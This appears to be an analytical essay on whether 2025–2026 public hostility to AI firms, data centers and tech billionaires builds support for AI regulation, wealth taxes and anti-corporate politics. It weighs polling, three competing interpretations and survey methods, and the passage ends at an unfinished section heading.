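# Does public anger at AI firms and tech billionaires build support for regulation, redistribution and anti-corporate politics?

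## What the backlash is and what would count as an effect

The backlash against artificial intelligence (AI) is a rise in public hostility to AI firms, their products and buildings, and the people who own them. By late 2026 most Americans said in polls that AI was developing too fast and that the government was doing too little to regulate it. Most also opposed having a data center (a building full of the computers that run AI and other online services) near their homes. Populist politicians, mainly on the left, see this hostility as a chance to build support for tougher rules, taxes on great wealth and candidates who run against large companies. The hostility may change what people want and how they vote, or people who already wanted those things may simply have added AI to what they dislike.

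The current anger builds on an older distrust of technology companies. In 2015, 71% of Americans thought these companies had a positive effect on the country. By July 2019 only 50% did, and the share who saw a negative effect had risen from 17% to 33%, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans have become much less positive about tech companies’ impact*. Critics at the time complained about privacy, data protection and manipulation on social media, as Rappler (2019) reported, and some politicians already wanted to break up the dominant firms. The press called this the "techlash". Mercatus Center's *Amidst "Techlash," Many Americans Still View Technology Industry in a Positive Light* argued that politicians and journalists were more hostile to the industry than the public was.

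Hostility to AI came on top of this, and it came early. Pew has asked every year since 2021 how the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park 2026) puts the share who are more concerned than excited at 37% in 2021, 38% in 2022, 52% in 2023, and between 50% and 52% in every year since. Nearly all the rise came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, as chatbots spread and before data centers became a national issue. Adults under 30 are the exception, with their share rising from 39% in 2024 to 55% in 2026. Because the overall share has barely changed since 2023, it does not easily fit an explanation of the politics of 2026 based on a new surge of worry about AI.

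### The mood in 2025 and 2026

Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,397 adults by telephone between March 19 and 23, asking whether AI would "do more good than harm or do more harm than good" in their day-to-day lives. Fifty-five percent expected more harm and 34% more good. In April 2025, 44% had expected more harm and 38% more good. Much of the change seems to have come from people making up their minds, since the share with no opinion fell by seven points and the share expecting more good fell by only four.

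Poll wording matters a lot here. A Gallup poll with Bentley University offered a middle answer, that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and 52% chose it. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) shows that 39% said AI does more harm, up from 31% a year earlier but no higher than the 40% in 2023. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares these two polls with Pew's and two others, reported in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) and ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026).

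| Source and survey date (2026) | Question | Negative | Middle answer | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University, March | Harm or good in daily life | 55% | None offered | 34% |
| Gallup, May | Harm or good | 39% | 52% | 9% |
| McClain and Park, June | Concerned or excited | 52% | 37% | 9% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July | Impact on the US over 10 years | 39% | 35% | 18% |
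| ABC News, October | Good or bad for society | 57% | None offered | 42% |

Roser included only polls that recruit people at random and left out opt-in polls, which anyone can sign up for, because of a notorious case. In one opt-in poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew asked a random sample the same question, 3% agreed.

Some polls are less negative. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump's Handling* (2026) reported that 46% of respondents viewed AI favorably and 45% unfavorably in early October 2026, compared with 42% and 51% a month earlier. In March, Fortune (2026) had reported an NBC News poll in which 26% of registered voters viewed AI positively and 46% negatively. People are also less worried about AI's effect on their own lives than on the country. In the ABC News poll, 50% said AI was good for them personally,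 and Quinnipiac found that 70% expected AI to reduce jobs overall, while only 30% of workers worried that it might make their own job obsolete. This gap matters for any theory in which people vote to protect themselves.

The majorities are larger on the pace of AI development and on regulation. Bull (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, reported that 64% agreed with that statement in October. In a Quinnipiac poll, 74% said the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, up from 69% in April 2025. Opinions on extreme risks are harder to interpret, because people can be somewhat concerned about something they think is unlikely. In September 2026, 73% told Quinnipiac they were somewhat or very concerned that AI could threaten human survival, but a month later only 33% in the ABC News poll rated the risk of extinction as high.

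In March 2026, Gallup asked about data centers for the first time, with a question on whether people would favor or oppose "the construction of a data center in your area to support artificial intelligence". *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reported that 71% of adults were opposed and 48% were strongly opposed, while 53% opposed a local nuclear plant. Quinnipiac found 65% opposed to data centers that month. Annenberg found 49% opposed at almost the same time and 61% by the summer. The main reason for the gap between Gallup's 71% and Annenberg's 49% is probably that Annenberg let people say they neither supported nor opposed the data centers, and Gallup did not.

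### What people are angry at, and what they might want

These figures measure opinion about at least four things: the technology, the firms, the firms' owners and the buildings. Opinion about each can change without the others changing, so the figures do not add up to a single measure of public anger.

Data centers are the clearest case of opposition that is partly separate from views about AI. While opposition to local data centers rose by 12 points in four months, Annenberg found no significant change in the share expecting AI to harm the country, and the share who thought government had done too little to regulate AI stayed at about 68%. Heavy users of AI were much less likely than people who never used it to be negative about its effect on the country (29% against 54%), but the two groups opposed data centers at similar rates (60% and 64%). When Gallup asked opponents for their reasons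 in their own words, half mentioned the use of resources such as water and energy. About a fifth mentioned traffic, crowding or other local effects, and a similar share mentioned bills and other costs. Most of the remaining answers were general worries about AI. A person could hold all of these objections without opposing large companies in general.

AI firms also have separate reputations. In the reputation ranking of 100 companies that Axios (2026) published with the Harris Poll, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, came 15th, with a one-point gap between Republicans and Democrats. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, came 68th, with a 12-point gap.

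Elon Musk of SpaceX and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta are both unpopular, but with different people. In an early 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 54% viewed Musk unfavorably, with a sharp party split, while majorities of both parties disliked Zuckerberg. Axios' *Zuckerberg deeply unpopular among U.S. adults in new survey* (2025) noted that the interviews took place just after both men had drawn close to President Trump. Verasight's *Americans have a negative view of Elon Musk* (2026) found 47% unfavorable to Musk, but this is not good evidence of a recovery because 16% chose a neutral answer. In a CNBC poll reported by Common Dreams (2026), more than two-thirds of people aged 18 to 34 did not trust the heads of seven AI and technology companies, including Anthropic.

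The possible outcomes differ just as much. Safety rules would govern how companies build and release AI. Antitrust law restrains monopolies and mergers and can break companies up. Redistribution moves income or wealth from richer people to others through taxes, transfers or public ownership. A wealth tax falls on what a person owns, not on yearly income. Anti-corporate politics means campaigns, on the left or the right, whose main promise is to curb large companies and their owners. Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks* collected examples from the spring of 2026, including a proposed one-time 5% tax on California's billionaires, Senator Elizabeth Warren's call for taxes on wealth and data centers, and a Maine Senate candidate who named "the oligarchy" as the enemy.

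Support for one of these outcomes is poor evidence of support for another. Mandatory safety tests for AI models would not redistribute wealth, for example, so a voter could favor them and oppose a wealth tax. A voter could also support redistribution without being angry, having picked up the idea from the AI companies. OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund and taxes on AI-driven returns in April 2026, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged billionaires to back higher taxes on AI wealth, warning that a mob would otherwise design worse ones.

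### From hostility to a vote

For hostility to AI to change an election result, four things have to happen in order. A person who dislikes AI has to blame somebody, and then has to want some policy as a result. The policy has to be salient, meaning that it weighs in the person's vote, which is separate from which side they take on it. And the ballot has to include a way to act on it. If, for illustration, half of the people dropped out at each step, 100 hostile people would yield about six changed votes.

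The public is less settled on whom to blame than the headline figures suggest. When Quinnipiac University (2026) asked whether the people and organizations leading AI development represent the respondent's interests, 47% said no, up from 37% a year earlier, but another 46% did not know enough to say. Mills (2026) reported in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* that Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in 2026, heard voters who "weren't really mad about any one very specific thing" and felt that the world was slipping out of their control. Anger of that kind could be directed at whoever is president as easily as at a technology company.

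Even people who have decided whom to blame may favor different remedies. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that 67% of Americans had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI. Someone who distrusts both the firms and the regulator might still want rules, prefer a local ban, or give up on the matter. The large majorities for more regulation suggest that most people want rules despite their distrust. There is no reason to assume that support for taxes would hold up as well, since the money would go to the government they distrust.

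Public anger at AI looks weakest on salience, or how much the issue matters when people vote. *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026), a collection by the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, includes a 2024 poll in which 76% of voters preferred a candidate who supports regulating AI. But asking about a single issue makes people think about that issue. After the November 2026 midterm elections, Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, asked voters what had driven their choice. AI came last, at 1%, Mills reported, although the same voters put AI companies and data centers among the industries they wanted Democrats to crack down on. The 1% may somewhat understate AI's influence, since voters angry about an electricity bill or a lost job may have named the economy instead.

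Finally, the choices on the ballot have to differ. According to Mamo, the governors of Texas, a Republican, and Pennsylvania, a Democrat, both grew more skeptical of data centers as election day approached. The Texas governor lost and the Pennsylvania governor won. When rival candidates converge like this, voters who care about the issue can't use it to choose between them. Policy may still change because politicians moved in advance, so counting votes alone can miss an effect. Local ballot measures avoid the problem of converging candidates because voters decide a single question directly. The side opposing development won 40 of 41 such contests.

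### Why a correlation can mislead

Much of the evidence about this chain shows that people who distrust technology firms are also more likely to favor some policy. That correlation could be due to a confounder, a third factor that affects both distrust and policy support and so makes one seem to cause the other. In American politics, the obvious candidate is party affiliation.

An invented example shows how large the illusion can be. In Party A, 80 of the 100 members distrust technology firms. Eighty percent of those who distrust the firms back a wealth tax, as do 80% of those who don't. In Party B, only 20 of the 100 members distrust the firms, and only 20% of each group back the tax.

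| Invented data | Distrust the firms | Of these, back the tax | Do not distrust them | Of these, back the tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party A | 80 | 64 | 20 | 16 |
| Party B | 20 | 4 | 80 | 16 |
| Pooled | 100 | 68 | 100 | 32 |

In this example, distrust has no effect on support for the tax. If every distruster came to admire the firms, 100 of the 200 people would still back it. But a pollster who ignored party would find that 68% of distrusters back the tax, against 32% of everyone else, and might well conclude that distrust of technology is driving support. The 36-point gap disappears when the pollster compares people within each party.

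The partisan gap in worry about AI has reversed. In 2021 and 2023, Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to be more concerned than excited about AI, but by 2025 the parties were level, according to Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025). In 2026, Roser notes, Democrats were more likely to be concerned, 56% to 49%. If Democrats favored taxing wealth more than Republicans throughout, the correlation between worry about AI and support for such a tax would have grown over those five years even if nobody had changed their mind about taxes.

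Political views can also shape opinion of AI firms. People who already dislike corporations may come to dislike AI firms because these are the newest large corporations, and people may adopt their party's view of a firm. Gottfried and colleagues found that 59% of Americans lacked confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly in both 2024 and 2026, but the share fell from 60% to 53% among Republicans and rose from 59% to 65% among Democrats. OpenAI's party gap in the Harris rankings grew from one point to 12 over the same two years. The presidency changed parties in between, and Axios suggests that Trump's embrace of AI may have reassured some Republicans. If so, politics shaped opinion of the companies, which is the opposite of the effect a backlash theory predicts.

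### What each method can show

A single survey with a random sample and careful wording can establish how many people hold a view, but it provides little evidence of why they hold it. Repeating the survey reveals change, which can count against a theory. If anger at data centers fed quickly into demand for AI regulation, Annenberg's figure for that demand should have risen along with its figure for anger, although four months is a short time and demand was already high. Interviewing the same people twice is better still, because the researcher can see which opinion came first, but an older resentment of the rich could have caused both.

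Statistical adjustment compares people who are alike in party, age, income and so on. Annenberg made this adjustment and still found that people who used AI were less negative about it. The method accounts only for traits that the pollster measured. Also, if hostility to technology owners leads some people to switch parties, comparing people within parties hides part of the effect the researcher is looking for.

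Survey experiments get around most of this. The researcher picks respondents at random to read a passage about, for example, AI taking jobs, while others read nothing or something neutral. In a large sample, the two groups will have about the same mix of parties, incomes and existing resentments. If they then differ in support for a tax by more than chance would explain, the passage caused the difference. In a conjoint experiment, people choose between proposals or candidates whose features vary at random, so the researcher can work out how much each feature affects the choice. That helps to separate, for example, the effect of a candidate's stance on AI from the effect of the candidate's party.

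An experiment, however, measures only how reading one passage once affects an answer that the respondent usually gives minutes later. Years of news about AI might have a much larger effect. Or the news might already have persuaded everyone whom the passage could persuade, in which case the experiment would show no effect even though the hostility had mattered. A passage about lost jobs may also raise fear without raising blame, so a null result there would not settle what effect anger at the owners has.

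Election results, by contrast, record choices with real consequences, but they don't show why people voted as they did, because ballots are secret and votes are counted by area. Residents who vote against a data center may want to punish tech companies, or they may want to protect their water supply.

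## Three views of where the anger leads

People who follow the backlash closely disagree about where it will lead. Some expect the anger to grow into a wider fight over concentrated wealth (the revolt view). Others think the anger is real but will produce safety rules, protections for children and local building bans, but not redistribution (the narrow view). A third group thinks that living costs, dislike of the president, partisanship and an old distrust of big business drive both the anger and the policy demands, so AI itself changes little (the common-cause view). Several writers hold parts of more than one view.

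### The revolt view

The best-known politicians in this camp are Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat who represents Silicon Valley. In June 2026 Sanders introduced a bill to give the public 50% ownership of the largest AI companies. His Senate office, in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, quoted him as saying that society could not let "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs" determine the technology's future. Khanna (2026), in *AI for the People*, called for a new social contract under which AI would benefit everyone and not "a tiny cabal of hyper-wealthy tech oligarchs". Both men treat control of AI and the distribution of wealth as one problem, as do the legal scholars whose proposal Sanders adopted. Writing for the LPE Project, those scholars described a tax on AI companies' equity that would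 raise revenue and give the public a voice inside the firms.

This account relies mainly on people's fear for their jobs. In jasmi.news' *AI populism's warning shots* (2026), the journalist Jasmine Sun uses the economic historian Carl Benedikt Frey's argument that people resist a technology when it threatens their incomes. The telescope put few people out of work and met little such resistance, while hand-loom weavers opposed the power loom, which replaced them. The New Republic's *Wedge Issues* suggested that anger over jobs lost to AI could exceed the resentment of the North American Free Trade Agreement that Trump exploited in 2016.

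But most workers do not expect AI to take their own jobs. The revolt view could still be right if people also vote on what happens to those around them. Andy Hall, a political economist at Stanford University, makes this point in *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, published by Free Systems in May 2026. He cites work by Stephen Ansolabehere, Marc Meredith and Erik Snowberg, who argue that voters judge the national economy by how people like themselves are doing. For example, a mechanic with a secure job might change their vote because their daughter has a degree but can't find work.

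Voters usually blame the president's party for a bad economy, but on the revolt view, job losses from AI could turn them against the rich because they can see who is responsible. The people building AI have publicly predicted that it will take jobs. According to jasmi.news, Sanders made a popular video largely from clips of AI executives talking. Sun adds that many people group OpenAI and Anthropic together as "Big Tech" and don't know how their policies differ. If so, a company that supports regulation may get little credit for it.

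The culprits' fortunes also have to look undeserved. Bernie Sanders calls AI a public resource, and his Senate office quoted his principle that when such a resource "generates wealth, the public should share in that wealth". Khanna objects to how the rich avoid tax, arguing in Common Dreams that most billionaires take no salary, live on loans against their stock, and pass the fortune to their children without ever selling a share. An income tax misses nearly all of this wealth, hence the slogan "Tax what they own, not what they report." Khanna (2026) put the value of the companies within 50 miles of his district at over $18 trillion, almost a third of the US stock market.

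Finally, tech billionaires spend openly on politics, which lets campaigners present a dispute about technology as one about corruption. Winsor (2026), in *'Smart Republicans Are Terrified'*, interviewed five Democratic pollsters and strategists, all of whom wanted the party to attack the industry harder. One of them, Alyssa Cass, said there was "no better way to show that you are against corruption". Ryan O'Donnell of the progressive polling group Data for Progress said, "This AI fight is *the* economic populism fight." Winsor also cites a Navigator Research poll in which 65% of voters in competitive areas agreed that AI executives are "part of a corrupt elite" who sell harmful products and use the profits to manipulate politics. That statement combines several accusations, and agreeing with a pollster's statement takes much less conviction than volunteering the same view.

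Sun calls the resulting attitude "AI populism", the view that AI is "an elite political project to be resisted". In Sun's account, AI populists hardly care whether ChatGPT is useful to them. Sun thinks the anti-elite mood of recent years is "transmuting into anger at AI billionaires", especially among the young.

If the revolt view is right, making people more afraid for jobs should increase their support for redistribution, not only for regulation. Anger at AI executives should also increase support for taxing rich people in other industries. Candidates who name the billionaires as the enemy should do better than similar candidates who don't. All of these effects should grow if AI starts to take many jobs.

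Organizers say they have already seen some of this. Maegan Llerena and Theo Oshiro of Make the Road Action, a progressive group that canvasses working-class voters, describe "a popular uprising that cut across traditional political fault lines" in *Big Tech's Millions Backfired in the Midterms*, published by In These Times. They want the new Congress to tax AI companies and guarantee jobs. But their survey supports a smaller claim. More than 77% of the voters they surveyed in part of Pennsylvania worried about the growth of data centers, especially because of electric bills. Someone with that worry might be just as happy with a lower bill as with a tax on AI companies.

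### AI leaders who fear a revolt

Some of the possible targets of a revolt also expect one. Dario Amodei of Anthropic makes this case most fully in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he predicts that AI will disrupt half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. When machines replaced farm labor, farmers could move to fairly similar work in factories. Amodei doubts that today's workers can make a similar move, because he expects AI to also be good at the new jobs that would normally replace the old ones.

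Meanwhile, the owners of AI would become much richer. John D. Rockefeller's fortune was about 2% of US GDP, equivalent to about $600 billion today. Amodei notes that Elon Musk had already passed that, with roughly $700 billion. Amodei can imagine AI companies and their suppliers being worth a combined $30 trillion, and personal fortunes "well into the trillions". He worries most about democracy, which depends partly on the economy needing ordinary people. If the economy stops needing them, they lose their leverage over the government.

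Amodei's remedy is progressive taxation, either general or aimed at AI companies. He defends it on moral grounds, and also warns that billionaires who don't support a good tax will get one "designed by a mob". Here he assumes that some large tax is coming anyway and that the rich can influence only its design. A billionaire who holds the narrow view or the common-cause view has no reason to accept that assumption, and could sensibly oppose every version of the tax.

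Amodei's description of the backlash as it stood in January is closer to the narrow view. In the essay, he says the backlash could be a "corrective" but is "unfocused", and that much of it targets things that aren't real problems, such as data centers' water use. He lists data center bans and "poorly designed wealth taxes" among the solutions that wouldn't address the real concerns.

In April 2026 OpenAI published its own proposals in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*, which it presents as "intentionally early and exploratory" ideas for discussion. It argues that "incremental policy updates won't be enough" as superintelligence approaches. The central idea is a Public Wealth Fund. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age* quotes the blueprint as saying the fund would provide for every citizen, "including those not invested in financial markets". The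 Decoder lists other proposals, including higher capital gains taxes for top earners and trials of a four-day week at full pay. The blueprint also warns of power and wealth "becoming more concentrated instead of more widely shared", which Axios reads as the same risk Amodei raised when he spoke of a mob. By June OpenAI had received more than 400 responses and was choosing whom to fund for further research.

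Other tech billionaires prefer remedies that would leave their wealth alone. Axios reports that Jeff Bezos of Amazon wants the lower-earning half of Americans to pay no federal income tax, while Musk wants the federal government to send everyone large checks. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, favors giving people access to AI's computing power instead of a fixed cash payment.

The sharpest criticism of these offers appears in Free Systems, where Hall argues that social contracts last when the people affected have fought for them. Franklin Roosevelt's advisers, for example, designed the New Deal under pressure from strikes and rival populist movements. An offer that AI companies make before anyone has organized to demand one is more like a proposal to settle a lawsuit that nobody has filed yet. If mass job losses did come, Hall expects the public to ask for much more than a wealth fund, including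 bans on AI in some sectors and far heavier taxes.

None of this is good evidence about voters, because AI executives have no special knowledge of public opinion and proposals to share the gains may also help their companies' reputations. Sanders told NPR that Altman "was not enthusiastic" about the plan for 50% public ownership when the senator raised it with him in private (*Sen. Bernie Sanders wants to give Americans more control over AI*).

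### The narrow view

Fewer people openly defend the narrow view, and the best case for it comes from how governments have responded to the anger so far. Hall collected the AI bills that state legislators had proposed or passed over three years and found that they concentrated on near-term problems, especially child safety and schools. The bills about work were modest, and most of them limited how employers could use AI to monitor workers or to make decisions such as hiring and firing. As of May 2026, Hall had found no state or federal bill that combined a forecast of mass job losses with populist remedies. Sanders introduced one the next month, the public ownership bill, but one senator's bill is weak evidence of what the public wants.

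Local building bans are the most successful product of the backlash. Hundreds of US jurisdictions have adopted or begun pauses, bans or other restrictions on data centers, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. In the summer of 2026, New York became the first state to impose a one-year moratorium on large data centers, and legislators in at least 14 other states tried to pass similar measures. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, also announced a moratorium, which does not look like a step towards a wealth tax. The commentator Matthew Yglesias, whom Hall cites, argues that opposition to data centers has more to do with NIMBYism (resistance to building nearby) than with AI.

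Semafor's *The year tech started losing* gives the broader explanation that voters in 2026 want candidates "who'll protect what they have", meaning their jobs, homes and time. This defensive mood supports rules and bans but may not support redistribution, which is also a large change with uncertain effects. The same article notes that tech stocks have surged, so anyone with an index fund has gained from the boom. Those savers might well support a safety law but worry about a tax that could lower share prices.

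The strongest argument for the narrow view is probably about coalitions. Semafor's *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* recounts how all but one Republican senator joined every Democrat to block a federal ban on state AI regulation. Sun told the podcast Bankless that "family first conservatives" in Washington now work with antitrust campaigners and environmentalists to push for AI rules. These groups can cooperate on chatbots and children because none of them has to give up anything it cares about. When the issue is who should pay more tax, the conservatives have strong reason to leave. Hall similarly found in polls that both parties support AI regulation in the abstract, but Democrats are much more interventionist than Republicans on specific economic policies.

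If the narrow view is right, support for safety rules should be high and similar in both parties, while support for taxing wealth should stay about where it was before the backlash. Telling people about AI's dangers should increase their demand for rules but not change their views on taxes. Anger should also fade in places that have blocked a data center or got cheaper electricity. Abigail Spanberger's successful 2025 campaign for governor of Virginia fits this view. GZERO Media (2026) attributes her victory to how she linked high utility bills to the idea that data centers should "pay their fair share" for electricity, which is a demand about prices.

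Supporters of the revolt view can reply that a larger movement begins with local fights. Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (2026) describes the same campaigns against data centers as "populist resistance" to an alliance between Trump and the tech industry, with progressives and Trump supporters on the same side. Sun explains the bans by arguing that people who feel powerless "grasp at whatever leverage they can get". A planning board can reject a building over its water use but can't tax its owner, so an angry resident who wants to win will talk about water. This is a good reason not to take the complaints about water entirely at face value.

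Child protection could work the same way. Semafor compares the campaign over chatbots to the one against tobacco companies in the 1990s, and says it comes easily to Democrats who already attack billionaires. Senator Chris Murphy told reporters that people want AI but "want to be protected from abuse", and immediately added that the AI industry controls the White House. If anything, though, the tobacco comparison supports the narrow view, because that fight ended with limits on marketing and large payments to the states and did not lead to a general campaign against wealth.

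### The common-cause view

The tech industry's allies argue most loudly for the common-cause view. Adam Kovacevich runs Chamber of Progress, a trade group that started with backing from Google, Amazon, Meta and Apple. After Democrats won the 2026 midterms, he said, "Let's not confuse an anti-Trump wave with an anti-tech mandate." Landymore (2026) quotes this remark to attack it in *Tech Industry in Denial That the Midterms Show Everyone Hates Them*, but concedes that Trump was very unpopular and that living costs were more on voters' minds.

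Kovacevich's group has taken much the same lesson from three elections in a row. When Democrats lost in 2024, Chamber of Progress' *New Election Exit Polling* blamed the party for chasing "corporate bogeymen" instead of lowering costs. When Democrats won in Virginia and New Jersey a year later, the group credited "tech optimism", according to Pluribus News' *Big Tech friends, foes trumpet vastly different election takeaways* (2025). The group's reading of 2026 would be more persuasive if any result had ever led it to a different conclusion. (The industry's critics also claimed the 2025 results for their side.)

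Independent analysts make a better case. David Shor's firm, Blue Rose Research, asked Americans about some 40 issues and found that AI ranked 29th in importance, although it was rising faster than any other issue as of January 2026. The Argument (2026) polled 3,008 registered voters around the start of June, and 27% said AI was likely to drive humanity extinct. Only 6% of all those polled put AI among their top two issues, and nearly all of those who thought extinction likely chose other issues. Lakshya Jain, who directs the magazine's polling, argued that the danger will remain theoretical to voters until they see AI's effects in their own lives.

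Hall points to social media as a precedent. In a post reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Do Americans really hate AI?* (2026), Hall wrote that Americans had been negative about social media for ten years, with protests and even a shooting at YouTube's headquarters, and that "no meaningful political action" had followed. That claim depends on what counts as "meaningful", since states have passed some laws on children's use of social media. But the precedent is a good reason not to assume that years of bad polls must lead to a crackdown.

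Living costs are the other main part of the case. Fortune (2025) linked that year's signs of an AI backlash to voters' worries about prices and jobs in Trump's economy, and noted that local opposition was partly about data centers' demand for power. Such voters might have punished the governing party just as hard without any data centers. But living costs are not a rival explanation where data centers have raised electricity bills, because AI is part of the reason those costs rose.

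Politicians may also be using AI to promote policies they already wanted. Sun's account of popular anger supports the revolt view, but on this point Sun supports the common-cause view, writing that "because AI" has become the new "because China". Sun writes that AI gives Sanders "a shiny new reason" to call for a billionaire tax or single-payer health care, both of which the senator already supported.

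If the common-cause view is right, the link between anger at AI and support for taxes should mostly disappear among people of the same party with the same general opinion of big business. An experiment that makes people angrier at AI companies should barely change the policies they want. The parties' attitudes should also swap when the presidency changes hands, so a Democratic victory in 2028 would make Democrats calmer about AI and Republicans angrier.

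Hall holds this view only for the present. The essay distinguishes anxiety from backlash, which Hall defines as including "concrete demands for tangible, punitive policies". Hall predicts a real backlash if unemployment rises by two percentage points and the public blames AI. Hall admits that the number is arbitrary, but bases it on estimates that the president's party loses about one point of the vote for each extra point of unemployment, so a two-point rise could have been enough to defeat Trump in 2024. Those estimates reflect ordinary anger at a bad economy, whatever caused the job losses, so a swing of that size would not by itself show that voters had turned against AI companies or the rich.

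### Where the views part

Distrust of companies and fear of the technology could each explain why so many people want rules for AI. On the narrow view, fear of the technology should matter most, so demand for rules should fall if AI came to seem safer. On the revolt view, distrust of the owners should matter more, so a safer model would reassure hardly anyone. Distrust would also matter most on the common-cause view, but it would be the general distrust of big business that existed before ChatGPT.

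A second dispute is over whether fear for jobs makes people want redistribution. The revolt view depends most on this link. Workers who fear automation could instead ask for limits on automation, as the narrow view implies, or blame immigrants or the president. Survey experiments can test the link directly.

Commentators also disagree about who would gain. Sanders and Khanna expect the left to benefit, and The Intercept (2026) credits opposition to data centers with helping insurgent progressives around the country. But its article is about Francesca Hong, who backed a moratorium and narrowly lost the Democratic primary for governor of Wisconsin to a candidate who wanted regulation but no moratorium. Republicans compete for the same voters. Il Foglio's *Hated big tech* (2026) mentions a congressional candidate in Wyoming who claimed to be the state's only protector "against tech billionaires",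 and a candidate for governor of Wisconsin who filmed an advertisement beside a cow and promised to defend farms from data centers. In the Navigator poll that Winsor cites, 62% of swing voters trusted neither party to manage the effects of Big Tech, social media and AI. On the common-cause view, this positioning matters little, and whichever party is out of the White House should gain.

The views also differ on whether support for taxing AI wealth would survive a campaign. Polls often measure opinion of a proposal before anyone has spent money attacking it. Hall expects more partisan division once the parties start to debate specific policies. Opponents can also offer a milder alternative. Khanna accuses tech billionaires of doing this by supporting a plan from California's governor, Gavin Newsom, to tax the assets that rich people borrow against. By Khanna's figures, that plan would raise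 $100 billion, compared with the $4.4 trillion that he and Sanders want to raise from a wealth tax. California's vote on Proposition 40, a billionaire tax, tested whether support for such a tax could survive a campaign.

The last disagreement is about whether anger at AI changes votes, and the two sides cite polls that seem to contradict each other. *The great American techlash* (Ball, 2026) reports that 56% of voters in the midterm exit polls called AI and data centers "crucial" or "a major factor" in their vote for Congress. But AI came last in Brent Buchanan's post-election poll, at 1%. Both figures can be right, because voters can call any number of issues crucial but have to leave most of them out when naming what drove their choice. Neither question measured whether voters would otherwise have chosen a different candidate.

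## Distrust of technology firms and support for regulation and antitrust

People who distrust technology companies are about as likely as everyone else to want AI regulated. Fear of AI itself predicts support for regulation much better, which counts against the view that anger at the companies builds that support. Distrust seems to affect who people want to write the rules more than whether they want rules. It may also make people favor antitrust action, but most of the evidence for this comes from polls that interested parties paid for.

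### What predicts support for AI regulation

The best test is a December 2025 survey of 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the UK and the US, reported in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026). Respondents rated their agreement with the statement "AI requires regulation" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The average was 5.3 overall and 5.4 in the US.

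They then ran a regression that adjusted each comparison for everything else the survey measured, such as country, age, education and income. The 95% ranges below, calculated from the study's standard errors, show roughly which values are compatible with the data.

| Comparison | Difference in support (points on the 7-point scale) | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Sees AI as a risk, not an opportunity | +0.63 | 0.49 to 0.78 |
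| High knowledge of AI, not low | +0.26 | 0.16 to 0.35 |
| High trust in tech firms, not low | +0.13 | −0.02 to 0.29 |
| High trust in government, not low | +0.12 | −0.03 to 0.28 |
| Left-wing, not centrist | +0.09 | −0.03 to 0.20 |
| Right-wing, not centrist | −0.04 | −0.18 to 0.09 |

Perceived risk and knowledge of AI predicted support, while trust in tech firms, trust in government and ideology did not. The most educated and the over-65s were more supportive, and education and age mattered about as much as perceived risk. People who saw AI as neither a risk nor an opportunity were the least supportive, so the survey may partly have measured whether people had thought about AI at all.

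Lundgren and Tallberg measured ideology with three questions, on income equality, public ownership and the government's responsibilities. These attitudes are close to the ones that make someone favor redistribution, but they had almost no correlation with support for AI regulation (0.02, where 1 would be a perfect correlation). Most of the public doesn't seem to share Sanders and Khanna's view that control of AI and the distribution of wealth are a single problem.

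### How much the missing link proves

The link between distrust and support for regulation was not statistically significant. Such a result may still be compatible with a large link, but here the range of plausible values is narrow and mostly runs against the revolt view. It extends from distrustful people being 0.02 points more supportive than trusting people on a seven-point scale to their being 0.29 points less supportive. When the researchers used a different model, which only measured whether people agreed at all, trusting people were more likely to support regulation, and chance would not easily explain the difference.

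A second worry is that support was so high that distrustful people couldn't agree much more than everyone else. This probably weakened every link in the study, but risk, knowledge, age and education were still clearly linked to support. The bigger problem is that the question was vague. A campaigner who wants to halt AI development and an executive who wants one light federal rule can both agree that AI requires regulation. Distrust could still make people want stricter rules, and this regression would not detect it.

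The regression could also miss an effect of distrust that works through perceived risk. Distrust of the companies may make people see AI as more dangerous, which may in turn make them want rules. The regression would leave out this effect because it compares people who see the same level of danger. Such an effect is plausible, because people who trusted tech firms less did tend to see more risk (a correlation of −0.37).

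If distrustful people were 40 percentage points more likely than trusting people to see AI as a risk rather than an opportunity, that would add about 0.25 points to their support (0.4 times the 0.63-point effect of seeing AI as a risk). They are otherwise 0.13 points less supportive, so their net support would be about 0.12 points higher, which is still a small difference.

Even a gap of 60 percentage points would leave a difference of only a quarter of a point. If fear of AI makes people distrust the companies, rather than the other way around, the regression correctly removed that influence.

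The unadjusted figures offer even less evidence that distrust goes with support for regulation. Trust in tech firms had a correlation of +0.04 with support, so distrustful people were, if anything, slightly less supportive. However, all these figures pool seven countries, and the link could be stronger in the US than elsewhere. The survey also predates most of the events of 2026. Lundgren and Tallberg planned their main experiment in advance but not this regression, so the regression deserves somewhat less weight.

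### What kind of rules people choose

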